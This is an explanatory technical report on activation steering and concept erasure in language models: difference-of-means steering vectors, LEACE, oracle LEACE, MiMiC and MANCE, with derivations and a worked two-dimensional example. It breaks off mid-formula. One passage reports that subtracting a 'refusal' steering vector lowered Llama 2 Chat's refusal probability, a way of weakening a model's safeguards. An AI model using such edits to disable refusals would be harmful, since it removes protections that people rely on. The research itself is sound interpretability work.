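# Least-squares activation steering: suppressing unwanted outputs of language models, and whether it carries over to agents

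## What does it mean to steer a language model by changing its activations?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it runs. The model's weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same. A developer who wants a chatbot to produce less toxic text can retrain it or put instructions in its prompt. With activation steering, the developer instead interrupts the computation at a chosen point, changes the vector of activations there, and lets the computation continue from the changed vector. Most often, the developer adds one fixed vector, called the steering vector. A somewhat more general change is an affine map, which multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector.

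Many ways of mapping a model's activations to new ones would make the model less toxic but also ruin it. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a map that sends every activation to zero, which perfectly hides the unwanted property but also hides everything else. One family of methods therefore sets a condition that the new activations must meet and chooses, from all affine maps that meet it, the one with the smallest expected squared distance between old and new activations. Researchers developed these maps on text. It is a separate question whether they also work for agents, which are models that act many times in an environment and receive the result of each action as their next input.

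### From text to vectors to the next word

Most language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly as follows. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, two blocks each compute an update and add it to the vector at every position. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward block works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each block, a layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size.

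The result is one vector for each layer and each token position. In this report, "activation" and "representation" both mean one of these vectors. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations.

Only one of them directly determines the next token, namely the last layer's activation at the last position. The model has a further matrix, the unembedding matrix, with one column for every token in its vocabulary. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, multiplying the last activation $h$ by the column $u_w$ of a token $w$ gives that token's logit, an unnormalised score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

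$$z_w = u_w^\top h, \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}.$$

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly includes a final layer normalisation between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. The formula here omits that step, so $h$ is the activation after normalisation.

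### Concepts, class means and the steering vector

A concept is a labelled property of a text, such as whether it is toxic. To see how it appears in the activations, a researcher collects sentences with and without the property, runs the model on them, and records the activation at one layer, for example at the last token of each sentence. This gives two clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each class mean is the centre of one cloud, and the covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. The diagonal entries of the matrix give the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how two coordinates vary together.

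Cross-covariance relates the activations to the label instead. It has one entry per coordinate, and the entry is positive if that coordinate tends to be higher in, say, toxic text. For a label $Z$ that is 0 or 1, with a share $p$ of the examples labelled 1, it comes to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

which is just the difference of the two class means times a constant. It is zero exactly when the means coincide. *LEACE* (2023) proves the same for any number of classes, and much of the later theory rests on it.

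The basic steering vector is this same difference of means, pointing from the source concept (the one to steer away from) to the target concept. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the standard method as

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At $\alpha = 1$ the centre of the source cloud lands exactly on the centre of the target cloud. This special case is mean matching.

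The idea predates large language models. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces it to arithmetic on word vectors and to image generators in which adding a certain vector produced smiles. The term "steering vector" dates from 2022, when Subramani, Suresh and Peters, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find a vector that made the small model GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence. They then took 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, averaged the vectors within each group, and added the difference between the averages to the vector of a new sentence. Adding the difference once left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but adding one and a half times the difference made the desserts "very tasty". Larger multiples often made the output less fluent, and it began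 to repeat words.

In 2023 several groups dropped the optimisation and used differences between activations directly. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They picked the heads of LLaMA-7B whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones and shifted those outputs during generation. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, using a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, and shifting along a random direction gave 31.2%. Shifting along the direction that a trained linear classifier used to tell true from false gave 34.8%, while shifting from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones gave 42.3%. The direction that best separates two classes is therefore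 not always the best one to steer along. Steering too strongly also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from only two prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", then added it to the model's activations at one layer. With a vector made the same way from a prompt about weddings, GPT-2 XL used wedding-related words in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the vector. The method also lowered the average toxicity score of another model, OPT, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text somewhat less fluent.

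A vector computed from only two prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for a behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.56, and adding it raised the probability to 0.86. But the probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly from 0.63 whether they added the sycophancy vector or subtracted it. Here too, large multipliers degraded the text.

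Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed why the subtraction matters. Activations cluster far from zero in one common direction, so the plain average over a set of texts mostly reflects that offset. When they took plain averages over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, the same tokens were closest to all three vectors, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy vector's closest tokens included "enchanted" and "magical".

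A difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples, including unintended differences. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. Under all five reassignments, the vector pushed the model more strongly towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. In one case, it moved the model about 3 units of log-likelihood towards the old letter and about 1 unit away from the intended meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. The problem appeared mainly in the later layers they tested, and on a different dataset of moral judgements the meaning had a larger effect than the letter. Still, a good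 score in the format used to build a vector is weak evidence about what the vector controls.

### Why a shift can suppress an output

Steering is easiest to analyze at the last layer, where adding a vector $v$ to the final activation adds $u_w^\top v$ to the logit of token $w$, whatever the preceding text. If $v$ points away from the column of an insult and is roughly orthogonal to the columns of ordinary words, the insult's logit drops in every context. If it drops by 3 relative to another word's logit, the odds of the insult against that word fall by a factor of $e^3$, about 20.

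Averages behave just as simply. Since a logit is a linear function of the activation, the mean logit over a class is the logit of the class mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_w^\top h] = u_w^\top\, \mathbb{E}[h].$$

When steering gives the source activations the same mean as the target activations, every token in the vocabulary has the same mean logit for both classes.

This does not extend to probabilities, because softmax is not linear. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, an insult and a harmless word, and the harmless word's logit is always 0. In one class of contexts, the insult's logit is always −4, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. In a second class, its logit is −8 half of the time and 0 the other half, which gives probabilities of 0.03% and 50%. The mean logit is −4 in both classes, but the mean probability is about 25% in the second, roughly fourteen times as high as in the first.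 This is entirely due to the spread of the logits, which mean matching does not change. This is one motivation for MiMiC, a map that gives the source activations the target's covariance as well as its mean.

The final layer normalisation adds a smaller complication. It divides each activation by that activation's own standard deviation, so the statement about mean logits is exact only for a shift made after the normalisation. For a shift made before it, Ferrando and colleagues note that the normalisation can be treated as affine only if the standard deviation is held constant. Singh and colleagues steer GPT-2's last hidden state at every generation step to reduce toxicity, which is at least close to the case the algebra covers.

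Even the statement about logits fails earlier in the network, because a shifted activation from a middle layer still passes through attention and feed-forward blocks. These are nonlinear, and the mean of a nonlinear function's outputs generally differs from the function's output at the mean input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when two classes have equal means, a nonlinear predictor such as a small neural network may still recover the class from the activations. The model's remaining layers are also a nonlinear predictor, so a concept can still influence the text after mean matching has hidden it from every linear classifier.

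The early experiments worked best in the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effect in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat at around layer 13. Subramani and colleagues recovered their sentences perfectly from layers 6 and 7 of 12, scoring 100 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with the intended sentence), but scored only 6.72 when they injected the vector just before the output. Their task was especially hard for the last layer, because a constant vector there nudges the same tokens at every step. That is poorly suited to producing a sentence in order, but it is a reasonable way to make insults rarer. The case for mean matching in the middle layers is mostly empirical.

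### Erasing, steering and swapping

So far the aim has been to move activations from one concept to another. Two other aims involve similar formulas. Imagine a single axis on which toxic activations average +1 and non-toxic ones −1, with equally many of each. Erasing the concept brings both averages to 0, so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. LEACE is the smallest affine change that does this. Steering moves the toxic average to −1 and leaves the non-toxic activations where they are. Swapping exchanges the two averages. For a steering vector $v$ of length 1, Gaintseva and colleagues write the usual recipes for the first and the last as

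$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v \quad\text{(erase)}, \qquad h' = h - 2(v^\top h)\,v \quad\text{(swap)}.$$

Erasing removes the component of $h$ along $v$, which sets the cross-covariance between the activations and the label to zero. Swapping reverses that component, which flips the sign of the cross-covariance. Steering with mean matching also sets the cross-covariance to zero, but it gives the classes the target's mean rather than a compromise between their means.

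That difference matters a great deal for toxicity. Singh and colleagues argue that a model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text has no particular reason to produce the non-toxic kind, and might even produce toxic text more often. The arithmetic at the last layer partly supports this. After erasure both classes share the overall mean, so the mean logit of a typical insult falls in toxic contexts and rises in harmless ones. If a developer fits the map on equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences and then deploys it where nearly all text is harmless, the map shifts that logit the wrong way in most contexts. This is an argument about mean logits, not a measurement, and the main toxicity comparison in *Representation Surgery* does not include an erasure method. Erasure is better suited to tasks such as predicting someone's profession from a short biography, where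 the classifier should not depend on gender at all.

Unlike erasure, steering applies only to source activations, so it requires a way to identify them. Singh and colleagues define their maps using the true label, which isn't available while the model is generating text, so in practice a rule called the gate has to predict it.

### A two-dimensional example

The maps are easier to compare in two dimensions than in 4,096. The following example is the report's own illustration, with invented numbers. There are two equally likely classes, with these means and covariances:

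$$\mu_{\text{source}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_{\text{source}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target cloud is centered at the origin and equally wide in both directions. The source cloud lies up and to the right of it and is twice as wide horizontally (a standard deviation of 2) as vertically. Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The test point, $(4, 1)$, is an activation from the source class. It lies one standard deviation to the right of the source mean, at the same height.

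## What is the smallest change that erases a concept?

How hard it is to erase a concept depends on the classifier used to read it from the activations. Linear classifiers fail exactly when the two classes have the same mean, and the formula for LEACE follows from this condition.

### When no linear classifier can find the concept

A linear predictor turns an activation $h$ into a score $\eta(h) = b + w^\top h$, and a loss function measures how badly the score fits the label $Z$. In *LEACE*, activations linearly guard a label when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every activation the same score. This must hold for every nonnegative loss that is convex in the score, including cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises.

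Equal class means are enough for guardedness. Suppose both classes have mean $\mu$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, the expected loss is therefore at least the loss at the class's average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(h), Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[\eta(h) \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b + w^\top \mu,\, Z)\big].$$

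The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always returns $b + w^\top\mu$, so no choice of $w$ beats a constant.

The converse needs only cross-entropy. If a share $p$ of the examples has label 1, the best constant score is the one that corresponds to probability $p$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, so at the best constant predictor the gradient with respect to $w$ is

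$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - Z)\,h\big] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z).$$

If no linear predictor does better, this gradient is zero, so the cross-covariance is zero too. The class means are then equal, by the formula in the previous section.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. For example, two bell-shaped classes on a line can have the same mean but different widths. More of the wide class than of the narrow class then lies beyond a cut-off to the right of the mean, so a rule that labels everything beyond the cut-off "wide" and everything else "narrow" is right slightly more than half the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because $w = 0$ minimizes cross-entropy in this case.

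### The LEACE map

Write $\Sigma_{xz}$ for the cross-covariance between the activations and the label. An affine map $r(h) = Ah + b$ turns it into $A\Sigma_{xz}$, so the map erases the concept exactly when $A\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. With two classes, $\Sigma_{xz}$ is a multiple of the difference of means $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and the condition is just that $A$ sends $\delta$ to zero. Among all maps that do so, LEACE minimises $\mathbb{E}\|Ah + b - h\|^2$. The solution is

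$$A = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{xz})(W\Sigma_{xz})^{+}W, \qquad b = \mu - A\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\Sigma$ is the overall covariance and $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix. The symbol $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one and otherwise ignores directions in which the activations do not vary.

The map first subtracts the mean from $h$ and multiplies by $W$, which whitens the activations, giving them variance 1 in every direction. The middle factor $(W\Sigma_{xz})(W\Sigma_{xz})^{+}$ is an orthogonal projection that keeps only the component along the whitened difference of means. $W^{+}$ then undoes the whitening, and the map subtracts the result from $h$. With $k$ classes, the projection keeps up to $k-1$ directions instead of one.

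The reason for whitening is easiest to see with two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$. Write $A = I - B$. An activation then moves by $-B(h - \mu)$, and the condition becomes $B\delta = \delta$. If $b_i$ is the $i$-th row of $B$, it has to satisfy $b_i^\top\delta = \delta_i$, and it adds $b_i^\top\Sigma\, b_i$ to the expected squared distance. Minimising each row separately with a Lagrange multiplier gives $b_i = \delta_i\, w$, so that

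$$r(h) = h - \delta\; w^\top(h - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Every activation moves parallel to $\delta$, by an amount that depends on $w^\top(h-\mu)$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Weighting those directions heavily would cause large, unnecessary movements.

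This argument holds whichever coordinates describe the displacement, so the same map minimises the expected squared distance for every inner product, including the one that defines Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to its variance. *LEACE* proves this for any number of classes.

Earlier erasure methods used orthogonal projections, since an orthogonal projection takes a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the condition $A\delta = 0$ fixes only the direction that the map removes, not the subspace on which the points land. LEACE uses the covariance to set that subspace. The result is usually an oblique projection, which moves points in a direction that is not perpendicular to the subspace.

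Singh and colleagues restate the formula with $\Sigma^{1/2}$ in place of $W$ and call $\Sigma^{1/2}$ the whitening transform, but the whitening transform is its inverse, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Multiplying the activations by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ changes their covariance from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma^2$, which exaggerates the long directions of the cloud. The restated map still sends $\delta$ to zero, so it erases the concept, but it is not the smallest change that does so. They derive their steering maps without this formula.

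### The two-dimensional example

In the example from the previous section, let the source class have label 1. Then $\delta = (2, 1)$ and the overall mean is $(1, 0.5)$. The overall covariance is the average of the two class covariances plus a term for the distance between the means:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{6.5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 \\ 0.38 \end{pmatrix}.$$

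The source mean $(2, 1)$ has a reading of ½, so it moves back by half of $\delta$ to $(1, 0.5)$. The target mean has a reading of −½, so it moves forward to the same point. The test point $(4, 1)$ deviates from the overall mean $(1, 0.5)$ by $(3, 0.5)$. Its reading is about 1.12, so it moves back by about 1.12$\delta$ to $(1.77, -0.12)$.

| Map | Test point moves to | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
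| LEACE | (1.77, −0.12) | 3.17 |
| Orthogonal projection through the overall mean | (1.40, −0.30) | 3.45 |
| Formula with the whitening reversed | (1.26, −0.37) | 3.70 |
| Oracle LEACE (uses the true label) | (3.00, 0.50) | 1.25 |

The orthogonal projection measures activations along $\delta$ itself, with weights of 0.4 on the horizontal coordinate and 0.2 on the vertical one. It therefore relies mostly on the horizontal coordinate, whose variance is almost three times the vertical one's. The formula with the whitening reversed relies on the horizontal coordinate even more.

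LEACE's advantage over the orthogonal projection is only about 8% here, but the choice of eraser matters more in real models. *LEACE* shows this by erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input of every layer and measuring how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better). LLaMA-7B needed 0.69 bits both unchanged and with random directions removed instead. It needed 1.73 bits with LEACE and 3.24 with an older method that also guarantees linear guardedness but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates.

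Much of the older method's effect therefore came from damage to information other than parts of speech. The rise from 0.69 to 1.73 suggests that the model uses linearly readable information about parts of speech, although some of that rise could also come from damage to other information.

Iterative nullspace projection, another older method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and removes the directions the classifier uses. On the small model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of part-of-speech tags.

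### Erasing with the true label

LEACE has to treat an activation the same way whichever class it comes from. A smaller edit is possible when the true label is available at run time. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, calls this version oracle LEACE and derives it from ordinary regression. Treat each coordinate of the activation as a random variable and look for the closest random variable that is uncorrelated with $Z$. This is the residual from regressing the coordinate on $Z$, with the mean added back:

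$$h' = h - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\big(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big) = h + (p - Z)\,\delta.$$

The second form holds for two classes, where $\Sigma_{xz} = p(1-p)\,\delta$ and the label variance, $\Sigma_{zz} = p(1-p)$, cancels. If the classes are equally common, every activation moves by half of $\delta$ towards the other class. In the example, the squared change is $\|\delta\|^2/4 = 1.25$ for every point, compared with an average of 3.17 for LEACE. The average is higher for LEACE because it has to estimate the label from the activation. Its estimate, $w^\top(h - \mu)$, averages ½ in the source class and −½ in the target class, but it varies a lot around those averages, which increases the average squared change.

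EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* covers the case in between, where the edit may be any function of the activation, affine or not, but may not use the label. The optimal edit replaces the label with its predicted probability $f(h) = P(Z = 1 \mid h)$:

$$h' = h - \frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(h))}\,\big(f(h) - p\big)\,\delta.$$

If the activation completely determines the label, this is the same as oracle LEACE. Estimating $f$ in thousands of dimensions is difficult, and EleutherAI suggests doing it with a neural network trained on a large dataset.

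EleutherAI warns that oracle LEACE can make a concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to read. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 in 60% of the activations of class 1 and in 40% of those of class 0, and is 0 otherwise. Guessing the class from this coordinate is right 60% of the time. The difference of means is 0.2, so oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 in class 1 and adds 0.1 in class 0. Both means are now 0.5, and no linear predictor beats a constant under a convex loss. But because the shift depends on the class, class 1 now has only the values −0.1 and 0.9, and class 0 only 0.1 and 1.1, so a classifier that looks at the exact value is always right.

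In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot add information about the label in this way, because its output depends only on the activation. EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is more useful with a frozen model, which cannot learn to exploit label information added by the edit.

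### Why the difference of means is a safe direction

Another argument, about adding a fixed vector to the activation, also leads to $\delta$ without using distance. Suppose a researcher labels statements as true or false, but the model uses a slightly different concept, such as what most people believe. In an earlier post, EleutherAI assumes that some linear predictor $\beta^\top h + \alpha$ reads the model's own concept from the activation. The researcher does not know $\beta$. The only other assumption is that this predictor beats a constant guess on the researcher's labels, under a convex loss that never increases as the score moves towards the correct label.

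Therefore $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. Otherwise the average score for class 1 would be no higher than for class 0, and by Jensen's inequality the predictor would do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top\delta > 0$ beats a constant guess when its scale and $\alpha$ are chosen suitably. So $\beta$ can point in any direction in the half-space around $\delta$.

Adding a unit vector $u$ to the activation changes the score by $\beta^\top u$. Only $u = \delta / \|\delta\|$ raises the score for every possible $\beta$, because for any other $u$, some possible $\beta$ makes $\beta^\top u$ negative and the edit pushes the model's concept the wrong way. This agrees with the TruthfulQA results of Li and colleagues, in which shifting along the difference of means worked better than shifting along a trained classifier's direction.

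The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. Some possible predictors have a $\beta^\top\delta$ close to zero, so the worst-case effect can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also assumes a linear readout, so it does not strictly cover steering in the middle layers. The argument applies to every linear readout that correlates with the labels, including unwanted ones. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions in which one answer letter always stood for "taboo", so a predictor of that letter would also have beaten a constant guess on the labels. Under the same assumptions, a shift along $\delta$ is certain to change that predictor's output too.

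### What a classifier can still recover

The main objection to LEACE is that two classes with equal means can still differ. After LEACE, every activation in the two-dimensional example lies on one line, and both classes have the same mean. But the standard deviation along the line is about 1.39 for the source class and 1.10 for the target class. If both clouds are Gaussian, a rule that labels points far from the centre as source is right about 56% of the time. Oracle LEACE leaves each cloud's shape unchanged, and a similar rule is then right about 66% of the time.

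Even linear classifiers can still detect an erased concept within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that when the concept correlates with the task, keeping the information needed for the task may also leave the concept partly predictable. It therefore trains separate linear classifiers within each task class, as well as a nonlinear one.

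*LEACE* illustrates the problem with a BERT experiment in which a classifier predicted professions from short biographies. It measured bias as the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasing gender lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. Even when men and women have equal mean activations overall, their means can still differ within a profession such as nursing.

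In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how well a nonlinear classifier can still predict a concept after erasure. They used middle-layer activations from 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. For each of the 39 combinations, they applied an eraser, trained a new two-layer neural network to predict the concept, and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common class. After LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average 18.6 percentage points higher. LEACE reduced the network's accuracy to chance in only 5 of the 39 cases.

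The researchers then projected out the two directions in which the classes' covariances differed most. This lowered the average leakage to 8.9 points, so differences in covariance account for roughly half of the leakage that remains after LEACE. This supports matching covariances as well as means, as MiMiC does. After both steps, almost no leakage remained for sycophancy, but 14.8 points remained for gender and 11.5 for safety.

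It is less clear how much this matters for steering. Avitan and colleagues train their network after the edit, so it can learn to use any information the edit leaves behind. A language model's later layers stay fixed, so they may not be able to use that information. The leakage measures how much could be recovered, which may be much more than the model uses.

### Erasers aimed at nonlinear classifiers

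Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE, a method that removes the remaining information step by step. It is based on the hypothesis that activations from ordinary text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that stays near this surface should damage other concepts less than an equally effective edit that leaves it.

MANCE first trains a neural network to predict the concept. For each activation, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest. It then finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, which approximate the surface locally. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions and reduces the activation's component along it. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every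 eight rounds, because each edit can expose information that the previous network did not use.

The strongest version begins with LEACE and the covariance step. Each method was tested with a limit on how much it could reduce accuracy on a second property, such as profession when erasing gender. With a limit of three percentage points, this version stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 cases. Across those 37, leakage averaged 0.0 points, and it reached chance in 32. With a limit of one point, leakage averaged 1.6 points across 33 cases.

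These numbers make MANCE look somewhat better than it is. The researchers reported the round with the lowest leakage on the test data, which gives a method with 60 rounds many more chances at a low score than LEACE, which has one. The evidence for the surface hypothesis is also less direct than it seems, because the comparison changed two things at once. The version without the restriction to the surface had leakage of 9.8 points at the three-point budget, and only 30 cases stayed within that budget. That version also replaced the individual limit on each step with one global step size, so either change could explain the difference.

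MANCE also takes much more compute than LEACE. In one test, fitting and applying it took about eight minutes on a GPU, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. MANCE has to search for the neighbours of each new activation, while LEACE applies the same affine map to every activation.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, seek a guarantee against every classifier. They train an encoder to turn the activation into a code that is statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, no classifier can predict the concept from the code, and the code keeps everything else. Training on a finite sample does not ensure either condition. On the same type of biography data, classifiers predicted gender from the code with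 about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with 74%. With the supervised version of Obliviator, the previous best nonlinear method in their comparison, profession accuracy was about 61% at similar gender accuracy.

*LEACE* conjectures that stopping every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. This is because an activation could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form, which no practical method could find and remove. The paper also notes that erasers fitted with one kernel, a way of measuring nonlinear similarity, have tended not to work against other kernels.

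Another recent approach has AI systems search for better erasers. d_model, which trains language-model agents to do research on model internals, asked its agents to invent erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing ones. It claims that the resulting algorithms are better than LEACE at hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers, with equally surgical edits. An agent that optimises a score against certain classifiers could easily find an edit that defeats only those, so the claim needs to be tested with kinds of classifier not used in the search.

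## What is the smallest change that turns unwanted activations into wanted ones?

Erasure brings the two classes to a shared mean by moving both of them. Singh and colleagues look for a map that moves only the source activations, such as the toxic ones, and leaves the target activations exactly where they are. Write $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ for the mean and covariance of the source class, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ for those of the target class. The steering function is then

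$$s(h) = \begin{cases} Wh + b & \text{if } h \text{ belongs to the source class,} \\ h & \text{if } h \text{ belongs to the target class.} \end{cases}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of the map, not the whitening matrix in the LEACE formula. The definition uses the true label. Target activations add nothing to the expected squared change, so the average over both classes is the source-class average times the share of source examples. The best $W$ and $b$ therefore depend only on the squared change within the source class.

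### Matching the means

Singh and colleagues first require the steered source activations to have the target mean, $W\mu_s + b = \mu_t$, which is enough for linear guardedness. Many maps meet this requirement, and the one that changes the activations least is a pure translation.

To see why, let $d = s(h) - h$ be the displacement of a source activation. The condition fixes its mean, $\mathbb{E}[d] = \mu_t - \mu_s$. The average squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its mean plus its variance around that mean, so

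$$\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2 = \|\mu_t - \mu_s\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big((W - I)\,\Sigma_s\,(W - I)^\top\big),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared distance between the means is the same for every map that meets the condition. The trace is never negative, and it is zero when all source activations move by the same amount, as they do for $W = I$. This is mean matching:

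$$h' = h + \mu_t - \mu_s.$$

Singh and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers, which lead to the equation $W\Sigma_s = \Sigma_s$. The argument above is shorter and proves slightly more. The bound $\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2 \ge \|\mathbb{E}[d]\|^2$ holds for any displacement, so even a nonlinear function cannot match the means with a smaller mean squared displacement than the translation. The same is true if distance is measured with any other inner product, provided that the condition concerns only the means.

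If $\Sigma_s$ has full rank, the source activations vary in every direction, and $W = I$ is the only solution. Otherwise $W$ can do anything in the directions in which they never vary. The solutions are then

$$W = I + X(I - P), \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions of variation and $X$ is any matrix. (The published proof has $(I - P)X$, which in general does not satisfy $W\Sigma_s = \Sigma_s$.) All of these maps move the source activations identically. They differ only on activations unlike any in the source class, such as those a gate lets through by mistake. This situation is common, because a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n - 1$, and activations can have thousands of coordinates. The translation is the safest choice, since it moves unfamiliar activations no further than familiar ones.

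In the two-dimensional example, mean matching adds $(-2, -1)$ to every source activation, so the test point $(4, 1)$ moves to $(2, 0)$. The expected squared change is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ within the source class and 2.5 over both classes, compared with 3.17 for LEACE, which works without the label.

Moving only one class can require a larger average change than moving both. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, which Singh and colleagues cite as a concurrent result, also uses the label but moves both classes, and its average change was only 1.25. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to the source class, the average change is $p(1-p)\|\mu_t - \mu_s\|^2$ for Oracle LEACE and $p\,\|\mu_t - \mu_s\|^2$ for mean matching. Leaving the target class alone therefore doubles the average change when the classes are equally common, but makes almost no difference when source examples are rare.

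Singh and colleagues present the result as a theoretical justification for steering vectors, but developers often go beyond what it justifies. It requires the vector to be the difference of the class means and the steering strength to be 1, because the means do not coincide at any other strength. It does not justify larger multiples, such as the one Subramani and colleagues needed to change their sentence about desserts.

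### Matching the covariances as well

Mean matching leaves the shape of the source cloud unchanged. In the example, the steered source activations are still twice as spread out horizontally as the target activations. This difference can still reveal the class and affect the output. Singh and colleagues therefore add the condition that the steered source activations also have the target covariance:

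$$W\Sigma_s W^\top = \Sigma_t.$$

The smallest affine map that meets both conditions is MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals". If both covariances have full rank, it is

$$W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s.$$

The formula is simplest when the two clouds have the same axes. The map then stretches or shrinks each axis by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. In the example these ratios are ½ horizontally and 1 vertically, so

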